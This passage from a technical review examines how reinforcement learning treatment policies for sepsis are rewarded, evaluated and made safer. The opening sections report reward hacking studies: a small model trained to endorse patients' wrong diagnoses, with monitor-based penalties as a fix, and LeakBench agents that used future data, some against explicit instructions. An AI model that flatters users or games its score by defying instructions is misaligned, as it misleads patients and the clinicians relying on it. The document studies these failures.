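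Two doctors rated the model 4.3 out of 5, about the same as they rated a specialised medical model four times its size. Their scores had a rank correlation of about 0.24 with those of the judge that supplied the entire training reward. Lai and colleagues call the judge's agreement with the doctors and with GPT-4.1 moderately high, but 0.24 is weak for the only source of reward.

A model can also please patients by agreeing with them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a medical chat environment to study this in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Each patient suggests a diagnosis, and half of the suggestions are wrong. A reply earns 1 if it agrees with a doctor's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. Always agreeing with the patient therefore earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5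 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. A model that ignored the suggestions would have to be right about three-quarters of the time to match that, so a less accurate model earns more by always agreeing.

Endorsing a patient's mistaken diagnosis breaks a clinical norm. The designers built in the loophole deliberately, but they did not prompt the model to use it. Wong and colleagues found that, in some versions, penalising replies flagged by a separate monitor returned reward hacking to its level before training. They measured performance as agreement with the doctor's answer when the loophole is closed, a measure that does not depend on the monitor.

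### Information from after the prediction

Language models now also build clinical prediction models, for which the reward is usually a score on held-out patients. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, to predict which patients would die in hospital. The data included items that nobody knows at admission, such as the length of stay and later procedures. A model that uses them scores well on past patients but is useless for a new one, because the hospital doesn't have the information yet.

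In September 2026, agents based on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra used such information in all ten of their runs when their instructions did not mention the time of prediction. When the instructions did mention it, neither agent used the information in any of its ten runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. In a chat run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did not use the information in either condition.

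The agents selected data because it improved the score during the run, not because training on the score had taught them to. A simple selection procedure with no language model did the same. The unconstrained result is therefore mainly evidence that the objective was incomplete. Ignoring an explicit instruction is more serious. In August, an agent based on DeepSeek-chat did so in nine of ten runs and one based on GPT-4o in four of ten, but Bao and colleagues lack the full logs of those runs.

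The behaviour breaks a rule of sound prediction research, which matters clinically because doctors might rely on the resulting risk estimates. LeakBench is designed to expose such errors, so its rates don't show how often they happen in ordinary work. The agent does achieve its score on the held-out patients, which makes this reward hacking. For the hospital, the same score is an estimation error, because the model would perform worse at admission. In the synthetic version of the task, one model's average precision, a measure suited to rare outcomes, was 0.45 with the later information and 0.27 without it.

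The repair was a program that traces where each variable comes from and identifies the ones the agent must remove. In the August runs, no agent used later information after this feedback. The same program tested whether the repair had worked, but performance without the forbidden data is a separate check. One repaired model had an average precision of 0.269, compared with 0.261 for a model built by hand. Bao and colleagues point out that when the feedback names the variables, the agent has little to do except follow instructions. When the feedback contained only the principle, a smaller agent also removed the variables in all three runs, but its average precision was 0.226. Independent clinical experts have not yet checked the rules or the labels that mark which data were available in time.

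## Why a high estimated value does not show a safe policy

The usual evidence for a learned treatment policy is an estimate, made from past records, that it would earn more reward than doctors did. That estimate nearly always uses the same reward the policy learned to maximise, so it cannot reveal errors in that reward. In the invented blood pressure example, a double dose of vasopressor earned 17.6 and a moderate dose 16.2. Even a perfect estimator would return those figures and rank the overdose first.

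Like many such papers, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) reports that its learned policy would cut mortality by a large margin compared with doctors. Yu and Huang used data from 14,012 patients in the Boston database and had a program infer how much weight the reward should give to changes in SOFA, blood pressure, lactate and other measurements. They concede that the guideline measurements in this reward reflect short-term effects, which need not correlate with mortality. Their new estimator, which varies less from sample to sample, doesn't solve this problem because it only measures the same reward more precisely.

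*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* calls this problem "reward circularity." It adds that policies trained on different rewards can't be fairly ranked by their estimated values, because each value is based on a different definition of success.

Estimation error adds to the problem, because searching for a policy with a higher estimated value also moves the policy toward treatments for which the estimate is least reliable. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes value maximisation as drifting "toward treatments the records cannot verify".

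### How few patients decide the estimate

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) relies on patients whose doctors did what the new policy advises. Suppose the policy and the doctors agree on 30% of decisions, independently at each step, and a stay lasts 15 steps. The chance that they agree throughout is 0.3¹⁵, or about 1.4 in 100 million, so a database of 20,000 such stays would almost certainly contain no match. For a three-step stay the chance is 2.7%, so the short-stay patients whose treatment matched would determine the estimate.

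In practice, agreement between the policy and the doctors is correlated from step to step. A stable patient may need no treatment all day, and the policy and the doctors may agree on that every time. This produces more matches than independent steps would, but they come mostly from healthier patients.

The standard measure of the problem is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

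Here wᵢ is the weight of patient i. If 100 patients have equal weights, the result is 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have weights of 1, it is 199² / 10,099, or 3.9, so the estimate is about as precise as an average over four patients.

Of the 3,855 sepsis patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. They call this count the effective sample size, but the formula for effective sample size also accounts for unequal weights and can give a lower number. These 25 patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common treatment for each state matched only 167 patients, who stayed for an average of six intervals.

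If the 25 patients were a random sample and 21% died, the margin of error on their mortality would be about 16 percentage points either way. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

With so little data, the choice of estimator can decide the result. Gottesman and colleagues split their patients at random 50 times and tried four estimators. Estimates from the two without normalised weights varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible ±100. Of the two with normalised weights, one also used a model of how patients respond, and its estimates favoured the learned policy over the doctors. That advantage disappeared with the other, which used the weights alone. The model's predictions were too optimistic, and some of that bias carries over to the estimator that used it.

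Softening a policy so that it sometimes gives other treatments, as the AI Clinician's developers did, makes more weights non-zero but leaves most of them negligible. Suppose 25 patients' treatment matched the policy throughout and 500 more patients' treatment differed from it once, which makes their weights 2,400 times smaller. All 525 patients now count towards the estimate, but the effective sample size is 25.4.

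Gottesman and colleagues recommend keeping policies close to what doctors do, so that more records are useful. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows this approach in sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis. It fits decision trees to doctors' choices, builds candidate policies from the trees, and compares them with policies from reinforcement learning. Doctors can read such a policy, and researchers can score it more reliably. But the approach is unlikely to find a better treatment that doctors seldom use.

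### The model of what doctors would have done

The weights also require the probability that doctors would give each treatment in each state, which nobody recorded. Researchers estimate it by training a model to imitate the doctors. Luo tested how much the estimated return depends on that model, using 8,472 intensive-care stays in which patients received insulin. Four imitation models predicted the doctors' doses almost equally well, yet the estimated return of a policy that never gives insulin ranged from 37 with one model to 75 with another, compared with 96 for the doctors.

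The estimate is sensitive because each weight is divided by the doctors' probability of giving the treatment. If doctors give a treatment 2% of the time and the imitation model puts it at 1%, the weight doubles at that step. The same one-percentage-point error on a treatment doctors give half the time changes the weight by only 2%. In sepsis data, Luo found that the imitation model was least accurate at low probabilities, and that a standard recalibration method made the largest weights even larger.

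For insulin, Luo therefore averaged over the four models and resampled the patients many times. The results were steadier, but the estimate for a policy that always gives the maximum dose was −26, below the lowest possible return of zero. Luo accepts this as a side effect of capping the weights, but capping can't fully explain it, because a weighted average of non-negative returns can't be negative, however the weights are capped.

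### Mortality and the gap between advised and given doses

The AI Clinician's developers plotted mortality against the gap between the dose their policy recommended and the dose patients received. Such a plot avoids these weights, and theirs was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same shape for their own learned policy, a random policy and one that never treats anyone.

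The reason is clearest for the never-treat policy, where the gap between the recommended dose and the dose received is just the dose received. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients given no vasopressor die, 20% of those on a low dose, and 50% of those on a high dose, who are the sickest. Mortality on the plot then rises from 10% at zero gap to 50% at the widest gap, so departing from the policy's advice appears to increase mortality.

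The resemblance also comes partly from how researchers define the dose levels. Most of the doses doctors gave were small and a few were very large, so three of the four quartile levels are small. Suppose the typical doses at the four levels are 30, 100, 250 and 1,500 mL of fluid. If a patient received 3,000 mL, that dose differs from no treatment by 3,000 mL, from the second level by 2,900 mL and from the third by 2,750 mL. These differences are close together on the plot, so a policy that doesn't recommend the top level has nearly the same curve as one that never treats.

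Levels of equal width would avoid this, but nearly all the data would fall into the lowest few, leaving hardly any for severely ill patients. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots altogether and would rather ask clinicians whether the policy's recommendations make sense. *Beyond Prediction* lists a related check that compares survival curves by how closely treatment followed the policy. It has the same weakness, because doctors' reasons for departing from the policy may also affect survival.

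The narrative-reward researchers tried to fix the method by adjusting for age, other illnesses, ventilation and several measures of severity. They also included a random policy for comparison, and its gaps were only weakly and inconsistently associated with outcomes. They take this as evidence that the associations for the learned policies were not due to variation in treatment alone.

The adjustment uses patients' condition at the start, so it can't account for someone who deteriorates on the second day, receives more vasopressor than the policy advised, and dies. The random policy is also too easy a comparison. If the gap is counted in dose levels, a random choice among five levels is on average two levels from the dose of a patient given nothing and two levels from the top dose, so its gap barely tracks the dose. A never-treat policy would have been a much harder test, because its gap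 is the dose itself.

The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, although the associations were weaker. This makes it less likely that the ranking is a quirk of the Boston data, but doctors in Amsterdam presumably also give sicker patients more treatment. The researchers describe the results as associations, not causal effects.

### Comparison with policies that ignore the patient

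A credible estimator should rank doctors above a policy that chooses treatments without using any information about the patient. Luo tested this on the Boston sepsis data with three rewards: survival alone, survival plus changes in SOFA and lactate, and NEWS2, the bedside score of deterioration. The table gives the WIS estimates, where higher is better.

| Policy | Survival | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 |
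|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
| No drugs | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.57 |
| No drugs or maximum dose, at random | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.57 |
| Always maximum dose | −90.47 | −9.44 | −4.60 |
| Any dose, at random | 86.00 | 14.33 | −4.47 |
| Random, at doctors' overall frequencies | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |

Under the survival reward, picking doses at random scored about 24 points higher than the doctors did. Ignoring the discount, that would mean a mortality of 7% with random doses, compared with 19% under the doctors. Luo concludes that such an estimator may not be reliable, but this result supports a stronger conclusion.

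In each of these estimates, one survivor, or a few survivors with stays of the same length, apparently carried almost all the weight. Luo's discount factor was 0.99, so a survivor whose reward arrives after 17 discounted steps earns 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.29. The no-drug policy and the policy that gives the maximum dose half the time both scored 84.29. The top score, 86.87, equals 100 × 0.99¹⁴, which is what a survivor earns when the reward arrives after 14 discounted steps.

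Under the NEWS2 reward, the best WIS estimate for a reinforcement learning policy was −3.79, well above the doctors' estimate. But random dosing at the doctors' overall frequencies did just as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned policy's agreement with the doctors was only 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the no-drug policy.

Luo also recommends comparing policies from reinforcement learning with an imitation policy, which is trained only to copy the doctors. If reinforcement learning does no better than imitation, its extra complexity has no benefit. The best-scoring method depended on the reward, and under the SOFA and lactate reward the imitation policy had the top score more often than any of the reinforcement learning policies.

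Comparisons like these can reveal a broken estimator with little effort, and a study that omits them gives readers little reason to trust its main result. They can't reveal a bad reward, because a policy that maximises a bad reward will also beat random dosing. An estimator can also pass these comparisons and still be badly wrong. In the insulin data, the no-insulin policy scored below the doctors with all four imitation models, even though its estimated value varied by a factor of two across them.

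### Scoring by outcomes outside the training reward

A second measure of success can reveal a bad reward if it includes outcomes the reward leaves out. Survival at 90 days, for example, would count deaths from heart damage that a reward based on blood pressure ignores. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* reports that a treatment's effectiveness and its safety over the whole course need not improve together, and that conclusions about a policy depend on which one researchers measure.

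The narrative-reward paper compared policies trained on four different rewards by outcomes such as death in hospital, days without organ support in the first week, time until shock resolved, and where patients went after discharge. The policies were about equal on mortality. The odds of death were about 62% higher when treatment was one standard deviation further from the narrative policy's advice, and about 65% higher for both the policy trained on survival alone and the one trained on SOFA and lactate. On the recovery measures, agreement with the narrative policy had the strongest association with good results.

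Two of the outcomes used to test the policy, death and discharge destination, had also helped to define its reward. A language model read each patient's discharge summary and graded the patient's course from 1 to 5, and the reward came from those grades. The summary included where the patient went after discharge, and the two lowest grades were reserved for patients who died.

The recovery results also have a problem of definition, because a day on a vasopressor can't count as a day without organ support. The narrative policy mostly advises light treatment, so patients whose treatment differed widely from its advice usually received a lot of the drug, and such patients have fewer support-free days by definition. The finding that patients further from the policy's advice received higher doses has the same problem.

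A second outcome, even one separate from the first, is still only a proxy for safety, and both are usually estimated from the same patient records. If sicker patients drop out of the estimates, both scores improve. Agreement between two rewards is therefore much stronger evidence in a simulator, where researchers can observe what the policy does, than in hospital data.

### Results by severity

A high average can also hide bad recommendations for a small group of patients. Listing the policy's recommended doses by severity can reveal them. This check doesn't require outcome data, so it works even when few patients received the treatment the policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues used it to discover that their policies withheld treatment from patients with the highest SOFA scores.

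Researchers can apply the same check to a learned reward before training a policy on it. With the narrative reward, higher doses lowered the predicted reward for patients with SOFA scores below 5. For patients with scores above 15, the predicted reward was higher for moderate treatment than for minimal treatment. The check would probably have exposed a reward that favoured leaving patients in shock untreated. But some of these predictions are for doses that few patients with those scores received, so a sensible pattern is only mildly reassuring.

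Estimating a policy's value separately for each patient group is much harder than estimating its overall value. If an estimate depends on 25 patients and the sickest group makes up 5% of the total, about one of those 25 will be from that group.

Luo divided the sepsis patients into 12 groups by how quickly their NEWS2 scores changed and how much they fluctuated. In one of the fastest-improving groups, a cautious form of Q-learning had an estimated value of −1.9 under the NEWS2 reward, compared with −3.0 for imitation, −3.1 for random dosing and −3.4 for the doctors. Luo sees the Q-learning result as a sign that reinforcement learning could help particular kinds of patient, but the estimator fails Luo's own test in this group because random dosing also scored above the doctors. The group is also defined by changes during the stay, which doctors can't know at admission. Luo suggests grouping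 patients by their initial state in future work, which would avoid this problem.

### Predicted survival in the last day of life

A policy's estimated value for a patient should fall as the patient approaches death. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, checked this in 18,472 sepsis patients from the Boston database, of whom 1,828 died. A standard program learned from a reward of +1 for leaving intensive care alive and −1 for death, and Nanayakkara rescaled its values to between 0 and 1. For the patients who died, the median value in their last 24 hours was still above 0.75.

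The scale runs from the lowest value to the highest, so this doesn't mean the program gave them a 75% chance of survival. The values also assume the best possible treatment from that point on, so a high value followed by a death is not strictly a wrong prediction. But if the values were right, better doses of fluid and vasopressor could have saved many patients who were within a day of death, which is hard to believe. Nanayakkara points out that a program can overestimate every value and still rank the treatments correctly, and that the small number of deaths may have contributed to the high values.

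Nanayakkara's alternative replaces the fixed discount factor with the patient's chance of surviving the next hour:

Q(s, a) = [1 − h(s, a)] × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here h is the probability that the patient dies within the hour, which a separate model estimates. E is the average over possible next states. Q is 1 when the patient leaves alive and 0 at death, so it can be read as the chance of surviving the stay under the best treatment. If h is 5% an hour for 24 hours and the patient then leaves alive, Q at the start is 0.95²⁴, or 0.29.

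These values separated survivors from non-survivors far better. Some of the improvement is expected from the training, because the model that estimates h learned only to recognise imminent death, from a sample with extra examples of patients in their final hour.

The two policies also gave different advice for patients who died. As death approached, doctors used vasopressors less and the new policy recommended them less, whereas the standard policy recommended them more. Earlier work had suggested that doctors used less because families had decided to stop treatment, but the new policy had no information about those decisions, and Nanayakkara does not explain why it matched the doctors.

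The new policy may avoid the drug because the model associates it with death, which would be another case of confounding by severity. Its overall recommendations fit this explanation. It recommended the highest level of both fluid and vasopressor 0.01% of the time, compared with 4.4% for doctors, and no treatment 60% of the time, compared with 28%. A policy can therefore make believable predictions near death and still withhold treatment. Nanayakkara does not claim that either policy is better.

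### Whether the records contain enough information

All these checks on hospital data assume that the records can be used to tell better treatment from worse. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested this on 33,779 intensive-care patients from two American databases. They trained 81 models to predict how three measures of severity, including SOFA, would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. They gave some models the actual fluid and vasopressor doses for those hours, and others only average doses.

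The actual doses barely improved the predictions. Replacing them with zero, or with shuffled doses from elsewhere in the data, changed the typical error by no more than 0.1 standard deviations. A separate model could not predict doctors' choices well, so the choices did vary, but Park and colleagues suggest that they did not vary enough to produce measurable differences in severity.

This doesn't show that the treatments have no effect. The models already had information on earlier treatment, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have failed to use the later doses. Doctors also treat patients more when they expect them to get worse, which could hide a benefit. And a treatment that lowered mortality from 13% to 12% would be well worth having but would hardly change the average prediction error. The result is harder to reconcile with the large gains that many learned policies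 appear to offer. If different doses of the same two treatments could halve the number of deaths, patients' severity scores should have varied more clearly with the doses they received.

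## Testing a policy against written clinical rules

A clinician can write down a treatment that a policy should never recommend, such as giving no drugs to a patient with very low blood pressure, and count how often the policy recommends it. Like a breakdown of doses by severity, this count needs no outcome data, and it doesn't depend on the reward the policy learned from.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to the AI Clinician. Three of them had helped develop the policy. The team followed a safety-engineering method in which experts list the hazards, then turn each one into a requirement the program has to meet.

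### Four hazards in sepsis

The experts chose hazards that represent giving too little or too much of each drug. Two of the hazards use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Treatment given | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians gave that treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
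| Low pressure left untreated | MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | Highest dose level, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Fluid withheld | MAP of 55 or less and CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Too much fluid | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest dose level, above 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

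The data came from the Boston database and contained 984,269 decision points. If the patients were the same 17,083 used for the original AI Clinician, each had about 58 decision points, so the time steps were probably one hour long instead of four.

Clinicians took a hazardous action at 21,489 of these points, or 2.2%. The original policy would have done so at 20,079, about 7% fewer, and a version retrained to avoid the hazards at 18,929, or 12% fewer. (The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions may fall under two hazards, or one of the figures may be a slip.)

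The totals don't show how often the policies left low blood pressure untreated, but they can be used to calculate a minimum. Festor and colleagues report that the retrained policy did better than clinicians on every hazard. Clinicians took 6,859 hazardous actions of the other three kinds, so the retrained policy took at most that many, and at least 12,070 of its 18,929 hazardous actions must have been cases of untreated low pressure. When MAP was below 55, the retrained policy therefore still advised no vasopressor and almost no fluid at least 41% of the time. The same calculation gives at least 45% for the original policy.

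This is relevant to the old dispute over whether the AI Clinician advised withholding treatment from the sickest patients. It often advised leaving very low blood pressure untreated, though less often than doctors left it untreated. The doctors mostly did this in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues analysed patient characteristics only for the doctors' decisions, so the policy may have advised withholding treatment from the same patients or from much sicker ones.

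### Why clinicians broke the rules more often

Festor and colleagues trained a model for each hazard to predict from patient data when clinicians took the hazardous action. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who had low SOFA scores and low lactate and were not sedated. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have decided to tolerate low pressure in these patients. Sicker patients more often received very high vasopressor doses despite high blood pressure. They may have needed the dose earlier and stayed on it by mistake. Patients producing little urine more often received large volumes of fluid, a common response that may not help the kidneys.

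They also mention time pressure, limited resources and circumstances missing from the data. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the dataset despite the exclusions. Some doctors may also have broken a rule deliberately, for example by keeping blood pressure abnormally high after a brain haemorrhage to push blood through narrowed vessels.

The counts don't show whether a doctor broke a rule by mistake or for a good reason. If the doctor forgot to reduce a dose, a policy that avoids the mistake is safer. If the doctor was right to tolerate low blood pressure in a patient who was awake and had normal lactate, the rule was wrong for that patient, and a policy that follows it more often is no safer.

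Hourly data may also make doctors look slower to treat than they are. If the dataset pairs each hour's blood pressure with the same hour's dose, a doctor who sees a fall at 2:50 and starts a drug at 3:05 appears to have left it untreated for an hour. The policy recommends a dose for the same hour as the pressure it is given, so it never shows this delay.

The policy's advantage over clinicians was statistically significant for every hazard except withheld fluid, and it held across a range of blood pressure thresholds. However, the test treated each decision as independent, and a patient whose pressure stays low for ten hours contributes ten similar decisions. The test therefore underestimates the uncertainty.

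### A penalty of 30 points

To make the policy safer, Festor and colleagues changed its reward. They kept the reward for survival and the penalty for death, but subtracted 30 points for every recorded decision that met one of the four definitions, then retrained the policy with Q-learning. They chose the penalty's size by trial and error, and report that 30 points was necessary and sufficient to change the policy.

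If survival earns +100 and death −100, raising a patient's chance of survival by one percentage point adds 2 to the expected reward. A single 30-point penalty for breaking a rule therefore offsets a 15-percentage-point gain in survival, and the policy will still break the rule whenever the estimated gain is larger.

The penalty removed only 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 hazardous recommendations, or about 6%. One possible reason is that the AI Clinician gives the same advice to every patient in a state. If the retrained version still grouped patients by state, and only 10% of those in a state had a MAP below 55, the average penalty for leaving that state untreated would be 3 points instead of 30, and a survival advantage of 1.5 percentage points would outweigh it.

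The penalty is also easy to avoid. The low-pressure rule applies only if the patient gets no vasopressor, so the smallest dose satisfies it, and the second-highest dose level satisfies the rules against overdosing. After retraining, the policy recommended low vasopressor doses more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that this may be an attempt to correct untreated low pressure. Recommending low doses would also be the smallest change that avoids the penalty, and the published dose frequencies don't show whether those doses would have been enough.

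### What the estimated values imply

The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with 0 for the clinicians. On a scale from −100 to +100, without discounting, the implied survival rate is (value + 100) / 200:

| | Estimated value | Implied survival |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0 | 50% |
| Retrained policy | 90 | at least 95% |
| Original policy | 99.5 | 99.75% |

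None of these is believable. About 77% of the real patients in Choudhary and colleagues' version of the Boston data survived, which would give the clinicians a value of 54. At the other extreme, with 99.75% survival, only one sepsis patient in 400 would die. Gross calculated that in Choudhary and colleagues' model, one patient in eight would die under even the best possible policy.

The value of 90 is also hard to reconcile with the count of hazardous recommendations. The 18,929 such recommendations average 1.1 for each of the 17,083 patients, or 33 penalty points per patient. A policy that made them could score at most 67, even if every patient lived. It might score higher if its treatment kept patients from reaching the dangerous conditions, and discounting would shrink the penalties. But the estimate may have depended mostly on a few patients who survived without any hazardous decision.

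Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty improved safety without substantially reducing performance. They correctly point out that a harsher reward should lower the estimated value, but for the same reason, the fall from 99.5 to 90 can't show what happened to survival. The fall could come entirely from penalties, at about one for every three patients, or from a rise in deaths from one in 400 patients to one in 20. Scoring both policies on survival alone would have distinguished these possibilities, although the survival estimates would still be unreliable.

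### Tests, penalties and hard limits

Researchers can test a finished policy against a written rule, subtract a penalty from the reward during training whenever the policy breaks it, or forbid any choice that breaks it. An earlier invented example shows how these approaches differ. In the sickest state, the algorithm estimated 60% survival without treatment, based on ten patients, and 40% with treatment. Suppose everyone in that state has a MAP below 55, so the rule forbids leaving them untreated.

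| Use of the rule | Score for no treatment | Score for treatment | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test after training | 20 | −20 | No treatment, and the test reports it |
| Penalty of 30 | −10 | −20 | No treatment |
| Penalty of 50 | −30 | −20 | Treatment |
| Hard limit | Not available | −20 | Treatment |

The 30-point penalty fails here because it offsets only 15 percentage points of survival, while the estimated advantage of breaking the rule is 20. That estimate is wrong because the untreated patients were mostly milder cases. If it were right, the policy would have a good reason to break the rule. A penalty therefore works worst where the estimate most exaggerates the benefit of breaking the rule.

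A larger penalty would solve this case but make the reward less accurate in others. Survival was already a reasonable goal, and the policy withheld treatment because of estimation error. If researchers later corrected that error, the penalty would still discourage the policy from breaking the rule when doing so would benefit a patient.

A hard limit doesn't depend on the estimate, and a program can apply it to each patient's own blood pressure instead of the average for a state. It would have eliminated all 18,929 hazardous recommendations, but it would have forced the policy to treat every patient with a MAP below 55, including those whose doctors may have been right to wait. Two limits can also conflict. The rule against withholding fluid requires some fluid when MAP and CVP are both low, while a rule to protect patients with fluid in their lungs might forbid it. And a limit doesn't improve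 the choice among the remaining treatments, so the policy may choose another rare treatment that had a few good outcomes by chance.

Testing after training doesn't correct the policy, but it gives the most independent evidence. The evidence is no longer independent if the same rules shaped the reward. Festor and colleagues trained their second policy to avoid four hazards and then judged its safety by the same four, so some improvement was to be expected. Training on some rules and testing on others would show whether the policy had become safer more generally.

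### Exact answers from a model checker

Festor and colleagues' rules concern single decisions, but a rule can also cover a whole course of treatment. Gross writes such rules as logical formulas, and the COOL-MC software calculates the exact probability that a patient in Choudhary and colleagues' model will satisfy them. One formula describes a patient whose blood pressure is low at some point, meaning that their average blood pressure is in the bottom quarter. The lowest probability any policy could achieve for this is 52.7%.

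So if a policy were tested in this model and 53% of its patients had low pressure at some point, almost none of that would be due to the policy. Other outcomes depend more on treatment. The chance of reaching a state with both a high SOFA score and high lactate ranges from 20.5% under the best policy for avoiding it to 41.5% under the worst. These bounds help in writing rules because they show how much a policy can be expected to prevent. Festor and colleagues' rules use a different way to avoid penalizing a policy for outcomes it can't prevent. Each rule forbids a treatment, and any policy can choose another.

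The same method can check a particular policy. The neural network that Gross trained would at some point give 10.3% of patients the highest dose of both fluid and vasopressor. Gross also suggests calculating how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, which is close to Festor and colleagues' first hazard. Gross doesn't report that probability for this network, but it would be worth knowing because the network gives no vasopressor in at least two-thirds of the states.

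Gross also used a hard limit in training, called a shield. Whenever the network chose a treatment that did not maximise survival in the model, the shield replaced it with one that did. The shield therefore enforced the model's predictions and contained no separate clinical rule. If the model wrongly predicted that very sick patients did best untreated, the shield would make the network leave them untreated.

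The probabilities are exact only for the model. Each state has a single average blood pressure, so a patient with a MAP of 50 may belong to a state that doesn't count as low. A hospital would need to check the individual patient's reading as well.

### Counting violations separately from reward

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) scores rule violations as a cost, separate from the reward. Its simulated sepsis patients come from models fitted to individual records. The reward falls as an approximate SOFA score and the vasopressor dose rise. The cost, from 0 to 3, counts how many of three violations occur: a vasopressor dose above a set limit, lactate of 4 mmol/L or more, and blood oxygen saturation of 88% or less.

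Scoring a policy separately on outcomes and on clinical rules can show when the two disagree. Wang and colleagues trained policies for groups of similar patients, some making decisions at fixed intervals and others choosing when to make the next one. Flexible timing slightly improved the average SOFA score, from 7.23 to 7.16, but reduced the time with lactate below 4 from 91.5% to 88.4%. A single combined score might have hidden this disagreement. Both differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and each policy was trained only once, so this is weak evidence of a real trade-off.

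Some of their training methods use the cost to adjust a penalty automatically. After each batch of simulated patients, the program updates the penalty weight λ:

new λ = old λ + 0.05 × (average cost − 0.1)

and λ can't fall below zero. If violations average 0.3 per decision, λ rises by 0.01. It keeps rising until the average falls to 0.1, which is two violations per patient over 20 decisions. This removes some of the trial and error in Festor and colleagues' approach, since clinicians choose an acceptable rate of violations instead of a number of penalty points.

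But the limit applies to the average, so it is satisfied if 90 patients out of 100 have no violations and the other ten have one at every decision. Something like this seems to have happened. With one policy for all patients and fixed timing, lactate was below 4 for 89% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, close to the maximum of 31 possible for that average. Nearly all the simulated patients must therefore have been below the threshold either almost all the time or hardly ever, with about one in ten hardly ever below it.

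Training also counts violations only when the policy makes a decision, and a policy with flexible timing can leave up to 36 hours between decisions. Such a policy could lower its count by making decisions only when lactate is low. Nobody has shown that a policy does this, and Wang and colleagues' final evaluation follows lactate throughout, which should reveal it if it happens.

A more serious gap is that the simulated sepsis patients have no blood pressure. In the equations that describe them, vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output, and only a learned correction could give the drugs any benefit. The reward penalises vasopressors twice, through the SOFA score and through a separate charge, and the cost penalises high doses again. A policy that never gave the drug could therefore score well on both reward and safety. Festor and colleagues' first hazard, untreated low pressure,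 can't even be defined in this version. (A second version, for patients with acute low blood pressure, does include it.)

Wang and colleagues present the simulator as a way to compare algorithms, and a separate count of violations is clearly useful for that. They don't claim that the simulator predicts the effects of treatment in real patients.

### Written rules for judging outcomes

Rules can also describe good outcomes instead of forbidden treatments. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, a language model graded discharge summaries using detailed written instructions. For example, new dialysis that continues at discharge strongly favours a grade of 3 out of 5, but dialysis the patient already needed before admission should not lower the grade by itself. Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them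 almost as closely as they agreed with one another.

The policy based on these grades recommended less fluid and vasopressor than the policies trained on survival or on SOFA and lactate. Agreement with it had about the same association with mortality as agreement with the others. Because sicker patients receive more of both treatments, this doesn't show that patients would do as well with less.

The instructions also contain a questionable rule, which gives the lowest grade to patients who die suddenly and the second-lowest to those who die after a long decline. The rule is meant to separate deaths that doctors might have prevented from those they could not, but the model is instructed to judge how abrupt the death was, "not explicit preventability". The reward therefore tends to be higher for a slow death than for a quick one, as it was in the AI Clinician because of discounting. Clinicians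 can at least find this preference by reading the instructions, whereas few would notice it in a discount factor of 0.99.

### The objection that rules are proxies too

A written rule is a proxy for good care, so it can fail in the same ways as a reward. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear threshold for low or high blood pressure and that central venous pressure is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient needs. Their rules allow a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 57 mmHg to go untreated for a whole day, although the usual target is 65. Tallying rule violations also counts an hour at 54 the same as an hour at 35.

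A policy can also pass every test and still recommend dangerous treatment. Festor and colleagues list hazards that their tests leave out, such as giving rapid fluids to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. The rebuilt AI Clinician's recommendation for the woman with fluid in her lungs after bypass surgery posed this kind of hazard, but it would have passed all four tests. The recommended fluid rate was 212 mL an hour, below the 240 mL limit, the vasopressor dose was far below 0.65, and her blood pressure was close to normal.

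The best reply is that a rule only has to identify something that is nearly always wrong, not describe good care completely. Clinicians can agree on such a rule much more easily than on a reward for a whole hospital stay. They can also read the rule, dispute its threshold and add another rule when they find a new failure. The woman's case could lead to a rule about fluid in the lungs, and Festor and colleagues designed their method to be repeated in this way.

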